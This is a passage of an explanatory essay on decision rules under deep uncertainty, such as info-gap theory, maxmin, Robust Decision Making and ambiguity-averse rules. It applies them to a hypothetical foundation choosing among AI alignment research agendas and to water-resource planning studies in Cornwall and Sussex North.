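Info-gap theory assigns no likelihood to any value of p. But to use a robustness of 0.34, the foundation must decide whether 0.34 is enough, which depends on whether p could plausibly be further off than that. In his FAQ, Ben-Haim calls "how robust is robust enough?" a value judgement. This is partly true, because the foundation must decide how much danger of failure it will accept. But it must also judge how far its estimate is likely to be from the truth, which is a factual question.

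In a passage that Sniedovich quotes, Hayes and colleagues object that such judgements contradict the theory's core premise. Their objection applies to analysts who say they know nothing about likelihood and then defend a decision on the grounds that large errors are implausible. But it would be unreasonable to forbid the judgement, since no one can act on a robustness figure without it. If the foundation believes that p is very unlikely to fall below 0.4, it should record that belief and use it when comparing agendas, instead of mentioning it only after the calculation to reassure the board.

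Mark Burgman, who co-wrote several studies applying info-gap theory to conservation, defended a narrower use of it in 2008. He wrote that people eventually have to choose a reserve to buy or a fence to build, and then want to know how wrong their working model could be before that choice gave an unacceptable result. Info-gap analysis can help them find out, but no method can guarantee that the model's actual error is within that limit.

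Sniedovich (2008), in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, answers that conservation researchers do not use the theory this way, but present it as a method for finding robust decisions under severe uncertainty. A 2006 paper that Burgman co-wrote recommended it as standard practice for planning reserves. Sniedovich also argues that making the choice first does not remove the problem, because the analysis still leaves out how the chosen option performs beyond the nearest failure. He quotes Ben-Haim's statement that people who understand a system well do not need info-gap theory.

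These replies do not refute Burgman's narrower use. The complaint about published studies concerns what researchers have claimed for the method, not whether the narrower use is sound. Sniedovich himself wrote in 2007 that the difficulty lies in presenting a local analysis as though it covered the full uncertainty. If the foundation has tentatively chosen oversight, it is useful to know that oversight will remove at least 4.2 points unless p is below 0.356, because the board can then discuss whether a p that low is credible. This test alone does not show that oversight is more robust than theory.

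*Response to Burgman and Regan* (Sniedovich, 2014) rejected a letter from Burgman and Helen Regan that had dismissed Sniedovich's criticism as "haggling over terminology". That description is partly fair to the dispute over whether info-gap is "really" maximin, since changing the name would not change any recommendation, but it is unfair to the objection about locality, which can determine whether oversight or theory gets the grant.

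### Does robustness track the chance of success?

Locality would matter much less if the more robust option were always the one more likely to succeed, because the foundation could then maximise its chance of an acceptable result without knowing any probabilities. *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2011) gives conditions under which the more robust option is also more likely to succeed. Ben-Haim calls these results proxy theorems because robustness stands in for a probability that nobody can calculate.

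For the foundation, success means that the agenda's expected value at the true p is at least r. Let P(a, r) be the probability that agenda a succeeds in this sense. Robustness is a proxy for two agendas, a and b, when:

ĥ(a, r) > ĥ(b, r) if and only if P(a, r) > P(b, r)

The simplest version of the theorem has these conditions:

- The results depend on one uncertain number. As it rises, both options get better or both get worse, though either may stay level for part of the way.
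- The sets are nested, and their relevant edges move without jumps as h grows.
- Both options have a robustness above zero and below infinity.
- Neither the sets nor the true probabilities depend on which option the decision-maker chooses.

One of Ben-Haim's examples is an animal that must find enough food to survive the night. Suppose it has an hour left and needs 0.9 units of energy. Its present site reliably yields 1 unit an hour, while another site is expected to yield 1.1, with a typical error of 0.1. If the animal stays for 0.4 hours before moving, it expects to collect 1.06 units, and if it stays for only 0.1 hours, it expects 1.09. After the longer stay, it survives if the new site yields at least 0.83 units an hour, and after the shorter stay, it survives if the site yields at least 0.89. The longer stay therefore succeeds in every case where the shorter one does, and in some others.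 This makes it at least as likely to succeed under any probabilities, even though the animal expects to collect less energy.

Oversight and interpretability have the same structure. At r = 4.2, interpretability succeeds whenever p is at least 0.2, and oversight succeeds only when p is at least 0.356, so interpretability succeeds in every case where oversight does. Given the payoffs, its greater robustness is therefore a reliable sign that it is at least as likely to succeed. The foundation could have reached the same conclusion by comparing the two thresholds, without an estimate of p or a horizon.

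The proxy theorem doesn't hold for oversight and theory, because a rise in p helps one and harms the other. Oversight fails if p is below 0.356, and theory fails if p is above 0.8. Suppose p has a 20% chance of being below 0.356 and a 10% chance of being above 0.8, which is compatible with a best guess of 0.7. Oversight then has an 80% chance of success and theory a 90% chance, although oversight is more than three times as robust. The theorem therefore doesn't help with this comparison, which the locality objection had already put in doubt.

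### Could a funder know that the conditions hold?

A funder can check some of the conditions directly. The payoff table shows whether two agendas improve or worsen together as p changes, and anyone can verify that the sets are nested. It is harder to be sure that the choice of agenda leaves the probabilities unchanged, because a large grant for research that also made AI more capable could alter p.

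Many comparisons do not meet the simplest conditions, because each option has its own source of error. For these, Ben-Haim's more general theorem requires "coherence", which means roughly that the info-gap sets and the true probability distribution share enough information to give the same ranking of the two options. He proves that coherence is necessary and sufficient for robustness to be a proxy when the result depends on one uncertain number.

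The innovation dilemma shows how much this requires. At r = 7, the novel research agenda was more robust than oversight. If the true values follow normal distributions centred on the estimates, with the typical errors as standard deviations, the novel agenda has a 63% chance of reaching 7 points and oversight has a 56% chance, so robustness ranks them correctly.

But suppose the estimate of 9 points for the novel agenda is 2 points too high on average. Its real chance of success is then only 50%, lower than oversight's, but the calculated robustness figures stay the same. The optimizer's curse makes such an error likely when a funder has chosen an agenda because its estimate was high. Nobody knows enough about alignment research to rule the error out.

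Ben-Haim himself asks how anyone could choose a coherent model without knowing the probabilities. He answers that agents with coherent models survive more often, so learning or natural selection will favour such models even if the agents never understand why. This could work for animals that forage every day, but a foundation cannot learn about takeoff this way, because takeoff may happen only once and a catastrophe might leave nobody to correct the model.

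Ben-Haim is careful about the theorem's scope, writing that greater robustness need not mean a greater probability of success and that his models are not coherent with many distributions. People who apply the theory have sometimes claimed more. Sniedovich quotes a 2008 paper in which Burgman and colleagues describe info-gap theory as seeking the decisions "most likely to achieve" an acceptable outcome. He also quotes Ben-Haim's 1994 warning that a measure of this kind "has no connotation of likelihood". A funder should assume by default that robustness does not indicate likelihood, and claim otherwise only for comparisons in which it has checked the theorem's conditions.

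### Uses that survive the objections

The foundation can use info-gap analysis to compare agendas that fail in the same direction, such as oversight and interpretability. A poor estimate of p or a different distance measure cannot change their ranking, but errors in the payoffs can.

When agendas fail in opposite directions, the foundation should compare their failure points directly. It can ask its advisers which is more believable, a p below 0.356 or a p above 0.8. If they say the lower one, theory is the safer choice, even though oversight has the higher robustness at 0.7. The advisers don't need to supply an exact probability, but they must make a judgement of plausibility that would be hidden if the foundation compared only the robustness figures.

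It is also worth repeating the analysis from several defensible estimates, as Sniedovich recommends. With r = 4.2, interpretability is most robust at estimates of 0.7 and 0.85 and ties with theory at 0.5. Below 0.5, theory ranks first. A board that disagrees only about whether p is 0.7 or 0.85 can accept the ranking, but if some members favour 0.4, the analysis has not resolved their disagreement.

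Info-gap analysis can also help when no one can say how large an error might be but the minimum acceptable result is clear. This is true of the payoffs, because the foundation has neither a distribution nor a believable lower limit for them. Each robustness curve describes what happens near the foundation's estimates, and the foundation should not take it as evidence that the truth is near them.

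Burgman's test is also useful after the decision. If the foundation funds oversight for its higher expected value, it can record 0.356 as the probability below which it would no longer expect to remove 4.2 points. When new evidence on takeoff arrives, the board can check whether a p below 0.356 has become credible and, if so, reconsider the grant before the next payment is due.

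## Compare other rules for untrusted probabilities

The expected-value and info-gap rules both start from the foundation's estimate of 0.7. Decision theorists have also proposed rules for people who distrust any single estimate. Some use no probabilities, and others use a range of them. In this comparison, the foundation has to put its whole budget into one agenda.

### Three cautious rules choose interpretability

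Maximin compares the agendas by their worst results. Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a scenario is how far its result falls short of the best available result in that scenario. For example, after a sudden takeoff, theory removes 9 points of risk and oversight removes 1, so oversight has a regret of 8.

Maxmin expected value needs a range of probabilities. It finds each option's lowest expected value within that range and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. The table uses a range from 0.3 to 0.9, which covers the probabilities given by the two board members who disagreed about takeoff.

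| Agenda | Worst result | Largest regret | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 1 | 8 | 3.7 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Theory | 3 | 7 | 3.6 |

All three rules choose interpretability, although it does not have the highest expected value at any p. It comes closest at p = 0.533, where it is worth 4.5 points and the other two agendas are worth 5.8 each.

This happens because the rules evaluate each agenda at the value of p that is worst for it. Interpretability is better than oversight only if p is below 0.375, and better than theory only if p is above 0.714. No single value of p meets both conditions, but maxmin expected value meets them by evaluating oversight at p = 0.3 and theory at p = 0.9.

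A foundation that needs to remove at least 4 points might still reasonably choose interpretability, since no other single agenda guarantees that much. The case for interpretability is much weaker if the foundation can divide its money, because with constant returns, an equal split between oversight and theory does better in both scenarios.

Maxmin expected value also depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the range starts at 0.4 instead of 0.3, oversight's lowest value rises to 4.6 and interpretability's to only 4.4, so oversight ranks first. If the range runs from 0.3 to 0.75, theory ranks first with 4.5. Mogensen and Thorstad object that the rule gives the most extreme probabilities too much influence. The Hurwicz rule softens this by taking a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected values, with weights the decision-maker chooses. Over the original range, oversight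 ranks first unless the lowest value gets more than 87.5% of the weight.

### Rules that permit several choices

Some rules only exclude options and leave the final choice open. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. The liberal rule is stricter and permits an option only if it has or ties for the highest expected value at one or more of those probabilities.

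With a range from 0.3 to 0.9, maximality permits all three agendas. Interpretability beats oversight at 0.3 and theory at 0.9, so neither rival is better across the whole range. The liberal rule permits oversight and theory but excludes interpretability, because at every probability in the range one of the other two is better. If the range starts at 0.4, maximality also excludes interpretability, because oversight then beats it across the whole range.

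In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) faults maximality because it can permit an option that is best under no admissible probability. But he also faults the liberal rule, partly because whether it permits an option can depend on what else is available. For example, the liberal rule does not permit interpretability when theory and oversight are both available. If the theory team withdrew its proposal, the rule would permit interpretability because it is better than oversight when p is below 0.375. If the oversight team withdrew instead, the rule would permit interpretability because it is better than theory when p is above 0.714.

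This seems less troubling for a funder than choosing an agenda that no board member would rank first at any value of p. The liberal rule is therefore a useful first filter, but the foundation still has to choose between oversight and theory.

### Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a method developed at RAND, an American research organisation, for testing strategies over many simulated futures. Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, used an early form of it for their comparison of a carbon tax alone with a combination of tax and subsidy, and also tested a subsidy alone. Their study went as follows:

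1. They built a simulation in which energy users with different tastes and attitudes to risk choose among three technologies and learn from one another's experience.
2. They defined strategies that adapt to events. The tax starts at $100 per ton of carbon and rises by 5% a year, but returns to its starting level if the economy stops growing. The subsidy ends once low-emission technologies have half the market, or if they have failed to reach a fifth of it after 15 years.
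3. They searched for plausible futures. The model had over 40 parameters, too many for them to try every combination. They kept 1,611 sets of values that fitted the available data, including energy use in 1995 and the speed at which energy technologies had spread in the past.
4. They looked for the parameters that most affected the spread of low-emission technology. These were how quickly its cost fell with use, how much users learned from one another, how averse they were to risk and how much their preferences differed. The damage from climate change became a fifth parameter.
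5. They ran the strategies over a grid of values for those five parameters and measured regret in lost economic output from 1995 to 2045.
6. They searched about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for futures that contradicted their conclusions.

The tax alone did best when users were alike, learned little from one another and gained little from falling costs. When these differences and benefits were larger, the combination did better. The subsidy alone was never viable. Robalino and Lempert concluded that policymakers should prefer the combination if they think the chance that early adoption has large social benefits is about one in three. The final search found a few more exceptions, such as futures in which energy costs had no effect on economic growth.

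Unlike info-gap analysis, which starts from one estimate, RDM starts from a large set of futures and looks for the conditions under which each strategy fails, so it takes into account failures far from anyone's best guess. It also encourages analysts to invent better strategies and test those too. However, someone must build a simulation and decide which futures are plausible, whereas the foundation could do its info-gap calculation by hand.

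The third step would be the hardest for the foundation. Robalino and Lempert could discard parameter values that failed to reproduce the energy market of 1995. Modellers could check a model of takeoff against past AI progress, but they have no past data on how much risk an alignment agenda removes, so they would have to choose the set of plausible futures largely by judgement. Even with their data, Robalino and Lempert warned against drawing definitive policy conclusions, because they could not relate every part of their model to the real world.

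### Does counting successes bring probabilities back?

Researchers who use RDM often recommend robust satisficing, which for them means choosing the option that does well enough across the widest range of futures or probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad ask what makes one range wider than another. Suppose the foundation requires 4.2 points and considers values of p from 0.3 to 0.9. Interpretability meets the requirement over the whole range, oversight over 91% of it and theory over 83%. Comparing these percentages looks very much like assuming that every p in the range is equally likely to be correct.

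If the foundation did assume that, it would have a single probability after all. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone who assigns probabilities to probabilities can average them. At the average of this range, 0.6, oversight is worth 6.4 points, theory 5.4 and interpretability 4.6. Robust satisficing would therefore recommend interpretability, which comes last under the probability the rule seems to assume.

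Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible reply that a set of probabilities need not be a sample space, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. On a view they attribute to the philosopher James Joyce, incomplete evidence can justify an imprecise opinion, and then no single number in the range is correct. A measure of how much of the range an option covers would not be a probability, so there would be nothing to average.

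They are not sure how persuasive this is. RDM researchers often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply also fails when an analyst counts futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one future will come about. Even if the reply works, the foundation must still explain why the interval from 0.3 to 0.4 should count as much as the interval from 0.6 to 0.7. The foundation's best defence would be to show that the same agenda wins under several reasonable weightings.

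### Why settle for good enough?

Mogensen and Thorstad also object that robustness does not require satisficing. The domain criterion, proposed by Martin Starr in the 1960s, chooses the option with the highest expected value over the largest share of the possible probabilities. For probabilities from 0.3 to 0.9, it favours oversight, which is best over 61% of the range, while theory is best over 39%. Herbert Simon's usual defence of satisficing, that searching for the best option takes effort, does not help when all the options have already been identified.

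Mogensen and Thorstad look to voting theory for a better defence. They treat each probability in the range as a voter. The domain criterion resembles plurality voting, in which each voter picks one favourite, and robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter supports every candidate they find acceptable.

Plurality voting is vulnerable to spoilers, candidates who change the result without winning. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone. If the combination's supporters split equally between two versions of it on the ballot, each version gets 30% and the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would also approve of the other, so the split would do no harm. The foundation could have the same problem if two oversight teams applied separately. If each team's proposal were best in half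 of oversight's 61%, each would get 30.5% and theory would win with 39%.

Approval voting avoids spoilers only if the standard for approval stays the same when the options change. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold to the regret measures common in RDM. In the foundation's table, theory is a spoiler under minimax regret. The rule chooses interpretability when all three agendas are available, but oversight when theory is removed. Removing theory lowers the best result after a sudden takeoff from 9 points to 4, so oversight's largest regret falls from 8 to 3 while interpretability's stays at 5.

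A fixed threshold also suits decisions about catastrophe, because regret can be zero even when the outcome is catastrophic. If the Earth were about to become uninhabitable and nobody could prevent it, every policy would have zero regret.

These arguments support a fixed threshold over regret, and approval voting over plurality voting, but as Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge, they do not show that approval voting is the best method. The foundation's table gives a reason to doubt that it is. At a threshold of 4.2, approval voting elects interpretability, although oversight has a higher expected value than interpretability over 87.5% of the range, and theory does over 69%. Raising the threshold to 5 makes oversight win with 76% approval, while interpretability gets none.

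The threshold therefore matters a great deal, and a board may struggle to agree on one. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* points out that individuals can settle on an acceptable result fairly easily, but a diverse group may disagree about both what to measure and how much of it is enough.

### Degrees of caution

Maxmin expected value considers only the worst probability in the range. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, propose a rule that takes the whole range into account but gives extra weight to bad cases. They have in mind someone like a manager who hears different probabilities from several experts and trusts some of them more than others. For the foundation, the rule is to choose the agenda with the highest value of:

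E_μ [ φ( V(a, p) ) ]

V(a, p) is the expected value of agenda a at probability p, and μ is the weight the foundation gives to each p. The function φ represents the foundation's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as maximising expected value. If φ bends downwards, each extra point of expected value adds less to an agenda's score than the one before, so a drop in expected value lowers the score by more than an equal rise would increase it.

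Suppose the foundation gives a weight of two thirds to an expert who says p = 0.9 and one third to an expert who says 0.3. The average is 0.7, as before. One convenient choice is φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx), where a higher α means more aversion to ambiguity. The table shows each agenda's score converted back into points of risk.

| Agenda | No aversion | α = 1 | α = 2 | Unlimited aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
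| Oversight | 7.3 | 4.79 | 4.25 | 3.7 |
| Interpretability | 4.7 | 4.66 | 4.61 | 4.3 |
| Theory | 4.8 | 3.99 | 3.80 | 3.6 |

Interpretability overtakes oversight when α reaches about 1.15. With unlimited aversion, the rule becomes maxmin expected value. The smooth rule has the advantage of separating what people believe from how cautious they are. Under maxmin, a wide range could mean that the board knows little or that it is very cautious. With the smooth rule, two board members can find out whether they disagree about μ or φ.

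The disadvantage is that the foundation must supply μ, which means assigning probabilities to probabilities. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, study a special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. That belief could be reasonable for an insurer with thousands of claims, but not for a foundation facing a takeoff that may happen only once.

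Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, address the worry that every expert is wrong. They distinguish structured models, which have a scientific rationale, from unstructured models, which have none but show how the structured ones might fail. In the foundation's case, each model amounts to a value of p. If Q is the set of values that the structured models support, an agenda's score is:

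min over p of [ V(a, p) + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) ]

R(p‖q) is relative entropy, which measures how far the probability p departs from q and is zero when they are equal. The formula selects the p that makes the agenda look worst, with a penalty for departing from the structured models. The parameter λ sets the size of the penalty, so someone more worried that the models are wrong would choose a lower λ.

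Suppose Q runs from 0.3 to 0.9 and λ is 5. Oversight's total is lowest when p is about 0.07, well outside Q. The expected value there is 1.6 and the penalty adds 0.8, for a score of 2.4. Interpretability scores 4.3 and theory 3.4. If λ is infinite, no p outside Q matters and the rule again becomes maxmin expected value. Fear of misspecification widens interpretability's lead here because its payoffs are nearly equal across scenarios.

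This rule offers less protection than its name suggests, because the penalty is infinite for any model that gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under every structured model. The rule can therefore protect against a scenario whose probability is too low in the structured models, but not against one that is missing from all of them.

### Changing plans and refusing information

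Rules that penalise ambiguity can cause problems when a decision has several stages. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) demonstrates this with an urn that holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Suppose a player wins $10 if the ball drawn is yellow, and otherwise wins $10 only if they bet on the right colour, black or red.

A bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, which has a known chance of two thirds. A bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, and that chance could be as low as one third. A player who uses maxmin expected value therefore plans to bet on red. Before betting, the player learns that the ball is not yellow. The chance of red could now be zero, while the chance of black is at least one third, so the player switches to black.

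A player who foresees the switch may refuse to find out whether the ball is yellow, even though the information is free. A player who does not foresee it can end up with a result worse in every case than that of another available option. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also show that a player who sticks to the original plan may have to let money already spent affect later choices. They consider such behaviour irrational and attribute it to aversion to ambiguity.

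In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that the player is making a reasonable trade-off. Information still has value, but so does commitment to the original plan, which the player can secure by refusing to look. In *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, Hill (2020) argues that critics have misapplied the consistency requirement. A plan covers only the situations that the planner expects might arise, and the critics assume that these are exactly the ones in their diagram. On Hill's account, people who dislike ambiguity refuse information only when accepting it would compromise other information they had expected to receive.

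This dispute matters mainly when a foundation pays in stages, rather than making a single grant that nobody will revisit. A board that used maxmin might cancel a free study of takeoff because it feared how it would react to the findings. Siniscalchi's reply suggests that the board could commit to its plan in the grant agreement and commission the study anyway. But this helps only if the board still believes in the original plan after reading the study.

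Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique excludes minimax regret and rules that leave some options unranked, such as maximality. But maximality has a related weakness. Mogensen illustrates it with two bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose one bet pays $15 if takeoff is sudden and loses $10 if it is gradual, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, each bet might have a negative expected value, so maximality permits the foundation to decline both when they are offered one after the other. A funder who uses maximality should therefore judge a series of grants as a whole.

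### Cluelessness and unawareness

All these rules assume that the foundation can list the important effects of each agenda and say roughly how large they are. Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when the long-run effects of an action probably outweigh the immediate ones, but nobody can tell whether those long-run effects are good or bad. Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. Bed nets save a life for an estimated $4,500 or so, while an average wish costs $7,500. But saving lives also changes population size, economic growth and technology, which in turn very slightly change the risk of human extinction.

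If extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives, even a tiny change in that risk could outweigh the lives saved directly. Mogensen argues that the evidence is too weak to show whether the risk would rise or fall. An impartial donor who uses maximality would therefore not be obliged to prefer the bed nets. He admits that he cannot prove that a reasonable person's probabilities must be spread so widely, and that his argument rests largely on intuition.

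Alignment research could have hidden effects too. Suppose each agenda might also raise risk by up to 5 points, for example by helping companies build more capable systems sooner. With p between 0.3 and 0.9, the lowest expected values become −1.3 for oversight, −0.7 for interpretability and −1.4 for theory. Under maxmin expected value, the foundation should then spend nothing, while maximality permits any of the three agendas or doing nothing. The expected-value rule still gives an answer if the foundation assigns a probability to each side effect, but Mogensen considers this naive because it understates our ignorance.

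The foundation is in a somewhat better position than Mogensen's donor. Its payoffs already measure the risk of catastrophe, so a remote effect has to shift that risk by several points to change the ranking. Effects that large are easier to look for than the distant consequences of a bed net, though the foundation may still not know how to estimate them.

Unawareness is harder to deal with. The foundation's table leaves out the ten-year stall followed by a sudden jump, in which oversight removes no risk and theory removes 9 points. Suppose interpretability removes 1 point there. Adding this column lowers interpretability's worst result from 4 to 1, so maximin switches to theory, whose worst result is still 3. Minimax regret also switches to theory, because interpretability's largest regret rises to 8 while theory's stays at 7. Both rules would switch even if the new scenario had a one-in-a-million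 chance. A chance that small would barely change the expected values, but they would have left out the scenario entirely before anyone thought of it.

Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure whether to endorse the idea that options which do acceptably in every known scenario may also be more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones. Interpretability is a counterexample here, since it does acceptably in both original scenarios but achieves almost nothing in the third. The foundation should use a search like RDM's to look for scenarios like the third before it chooses a rule, because adding one scenario can change the result under any rule.

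## Learn from water planning

Water companies choose between projects under deep uncertainty, and they have better data than the foundation does. A reservoir lasts for decades, but its owner has to choose its size before knowing how much rain will fall or how many people will need the water. BusinessLDN's *Driving investment in London's water infrastructure* (2025) refers to a need for an extra 1 billion litres a day by 2050 and plans for a new reservoir near Abingdon to serve London and the wider south-east. Thames Water, London's largest water company, says it needs over £18 billion of capital investment between 2025 and 2030.

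*Using Information-Gap Decision Theory for Water Resources Planning Under Severe Uncertainty* (Korteling, Dessai and Kapelan, 2012) explains why river forecasts disagree. A planner starts with a scenario for greenhouse gas emissions and feeds it into a global climate model. A regional model adds local detail, and another model turns the weather into river flows. Each step adds uncertainty, and any resulting probabilities depend heavily on which global model the planner chose. Demand is at least as hard to predict. In South West Water's 2009 plan, the range of uncertainty was almost twice as wide for demand as for supply.

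Water companies in England and Wales have traditionally handled uncertainty with a safety margin called headroom. They give each uncertain quantity a probability distribution, combine the distributions in a simulation, and add some percentile of the result to the demand forecast. They then look for the cheapest projects that cover the total. Korteling and colleagues object that the distributions and the percentile are arbitrary, and that the method does not show how a project performs once conditions go beyond the margin.

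Hipel and Ben-Haim proposed info-gap models for water management in 1999, using illustrative problems about river catchments. When Korteling and colleagues tried info-gap theory on a reservoir in Cornwall, they knew of no other application to water resources.

### A reservoir in Cornwall

The Drift reservoir holds 1,200 megalitres (a megalitre is a million litres) and supplies about 89% of the water used around Penzance. Korteling and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the system:

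1. They listed 81 options, such as enlarging the reservoir, bringing in more water from the regional network, helping households use less, and fitting homes to collect rainwater or reuse greywater (waste water from baths and basins).
2. They identified nine uncertain inputs. Three concerned supply, five concerned demand and one was the cost of electricity.
3. They took their requirement from South West Water's promise to customers, which was a hosepipe ban no more than once in 20 years.
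4. They simulated the reservoir day by day for 25 years, using river flows from 1962 to 1986 adjusted for climate change.
5. They repeated the simulation with all the inputs slightly worse each time. Each step was a tenth of the range that the standard method recognises for that input, so level 10 is the edge of that range. Four inputs, including the effect of climate change on river flow, went past level 10 until the reservoir ran dry.

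At level 5, for example, growth has pushed demand 5% above the forecast, and changes in the surrounding land have cut supply by 5%. The table shows when some of the options failed, meaning the reservoir was empty.

| Option | Level of uncertainty at which it failed |
|---|---|
| Efficiency measures alone | About 5 or 6 |
| An extra megalitre a day from the regional network | Before 10 |
| Reservoir enlarged by 200 megalitres | Before 10 |
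| Efficiency in half of homes, plus the extra regional water | About 12 |
| Greywater reuse in half of homes, plus the extra regional water | About 14 |
| Rainwater and greywater systems in 75% of homes | About 14 |
| Reservoir enlarged by 300 or 400 megalitres | Beyond 10 |

The headroom calculation covers conditions only up to about level 5, where most of the options still work reasonably well. A planner who stopped there could not tell which options were about to fail and which would keep working at much higher levels. The table also shows that efficiency measures and extra regional water each failed before level 10, but together lasted until about level 12.

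To draw robustness curves, Korteling and colleagues measured how bad a shortage was by multiplying the probability that the reservoir would fall below its drought curve (the lowest acceptable level for the time of year) by the average size of the shortfall. If the highest score the company could accept was about 60 or less, rainwater and greywater systems in 75% of homes were more robust than a 200-megalitre enlargement. At slightly higher scores the enlargement was more robust, but it soon failed altogether and the household systems were again more robust.

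The choice of requirement mattered even more. Only the reservoir enlargements kept the water from dropping below the drought curve more than once in 20 years. If the company allowed a drop once in 10 years, many household measures also met the requirement. Three of them kept the reservoir from running dry at much higher levels of uncertainty than the 200-megalitre enlargement did, so the enlargement was better at preventing frequent shortages but worse at preventing a disastrous one. A foundation that sets a minimum average reduction in risk should ask whether it worries more about the average or about the scenario in which its research achieves almost nothing.

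Korteling and colleagues also scored the options on cost, carbon emissions, environmental impact, local self-sufficiency and public acceptance. At level 5, combinations of household measures came first under most weightings, and the enlargements ranked low unless water availability got extra weight. These rankings partly reflect the researchers' own judgement, because they assigned the public acceptance scores themselves.

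They were also unsure whether the same options would still be best if supply and demand did not worsen together. Moving every input in its worst direction takes much less computing, but demand need not grow fastest in a very dry future.

### Info-gap against other methods

Matrosov, Woods and Harou applied info-gap theory and RDM to the Thames basin in 2013 and got a different best plan from each. Such methods differ partly in the futures they cover. An info-gap analysis that worsens all the inputs in proportion leaves out many other combinations, whereas RDM samples futures from across the whole range.

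The two methods can also give similar results. In 2012 Hall, Lempert and colleagues used both to compare paths for greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might have a threshold beyond which it changes abruptly. The methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations", according to the study's abstract in Technion's *Ecological and Environmental Economics*. They differed in the order of their steps and in how they treated gains, losses and imprecise probabilities.

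In *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, Roach, Kapelan and colleagues traced a disagreement to its cause by comparing info-gap theory with robust optimisation, in which an algorithm searches for plans that succeed in as many scenarios as possible at the lowest cost. Their case study was based on Sussex North, an area of south-east England under serious water stress.

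The researchers combined 72 supply scenarios with four demand scenarios to get 288 futures, each 50 years long. Customers had accepted the service of the previous 50 years, so the researchers treated it as good enough and required plans to do at least as well. They calculated that the existing system would have had a deficit on 20 of the 18,263 days in that period, with a total shortfall of 388 megalitres. Multiplying the share of days in deficit by the shortfall gives 0.425, and a plan succeeded in a future if its score was no higher than that.

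The robust optimisation algorithm bred and tested plans over 500 generations and counted each plan's successes across all 288 futures. For info-gap, the researchers generated 28,000 plans at random. They ranked the supply and demand scenarios by severity. They then tested each plan from the middle of both rankings, moving outwards to neighbouring scenarios for as long as the plan kept succeeding.

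The info-gap plans cost more at every level of robustness. Under info-gap, a plan had to cost over £60 million to count as even 2% robust. Roach and colleagues attribute the higher costs to scenarios that stop the search early. For example, one scenario might have a severe early drought, and another a larger total shortfall that comes mostly later. The first ranks as milder because its total shortfall is smaller. A cheap plan that adds water later fails in the first scenario, so the search stops before reaching the second, in which the plan would have succeeded.

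The higher cost therefore does not show that info-gap gives worse advice. A plan's info-gap score included only the successes that the search could reach from the middle, while its robust optimisation score included every success. The info-gap score can never exceed the robust optimisation score, so a company must spend at least as much to reach a given percentage under info-gap. Ranking whole futures by severity is also an unusual way to use info-gap theory. Matrosov and colleagues avoided the problem by varying river flows continuously.

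The two methods produced plans with much in common. Every plan with robustness above 60% included a new abstraction point on the River Arun and a pipeline to refill an existing reservoir with excess winter water. The plans differed mainly in what else they built first. Info-gap plans often started with a large new reservoir, with a capital cost of £47.8 million, while robust optimisation plans usually started with a £36.7 million scheme to reuse treated waste water and added smaller sources later.

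A foundation would find it even harder to rank its scenarios by severity, because no single ranking works for both the oversight and theory agendas. A ten-year stall followed by a sudden jump is the worst case for oversight but one of the best for theory.

### Does the starting estimate matter?

Sniedovich objected that info-gap theory searches around a single guess. Roach and colleagues tested this by starting from milder and harsher scenarios as well as the middle ones. The plans hardly changed at high levels of robustness, but at levels below 50%, starting from a milder scenario produced cheaper plans.

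This is more reassuring for water companies than for the foundation, whose ranking of oversight and theory reversed when the estimate of p moved from 0.7 to 0.5. Less rain and more demand make every water plan perform worse, but a sudden takeoff makes oversight research less useful and theory more useful.

Flood researchers have also looked for evidence to support the estimate. Hine and Hall (2010) studied the catchment of the River Trent, using statistics for natural variation in floods and an info-gap model for gaps in knowledge. Rivers with similar hydrology tend to have similar flood statistics, so records from gauged rivers can suggest an estimate for a similar river without a gauge. Hine and Hall assumed the truth would lie near the estimate, but did not say how near.

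Sniedovich replied that this assumption is not part of info-gap theory and conflicts with its claim to need no likelihoods. He quoted a 2009 Environment Agency report on an earlier flood study. The study had assumed that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate, and the report said that relying on this under severe uncertainty "appears paradoxical". Similar rivers do provide some evidence about the true values, and an analyst can state that evidence openly, but the foundation has no similar takeoffs to consult.

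### How the measure can pick the winner

Even planners who agree on the futures and the options may disagree about what "robust" means. Herman and colleagues compared several robustness measures in 2015 and, as Roach and colleagues report, found that they ranked the same solutions differently. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, draw on two later papers to explain why:

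- Some measures use a plan's own results, while others compare it with the alternatives.
- Giuliani and Castelletti (2016) emphasise that measures differ in how much weight they give to extreme futures.
- McPhail and colleagues (2018) point out that measures also combine results across futures in different ways, such as by taking the average or the standard deviation.

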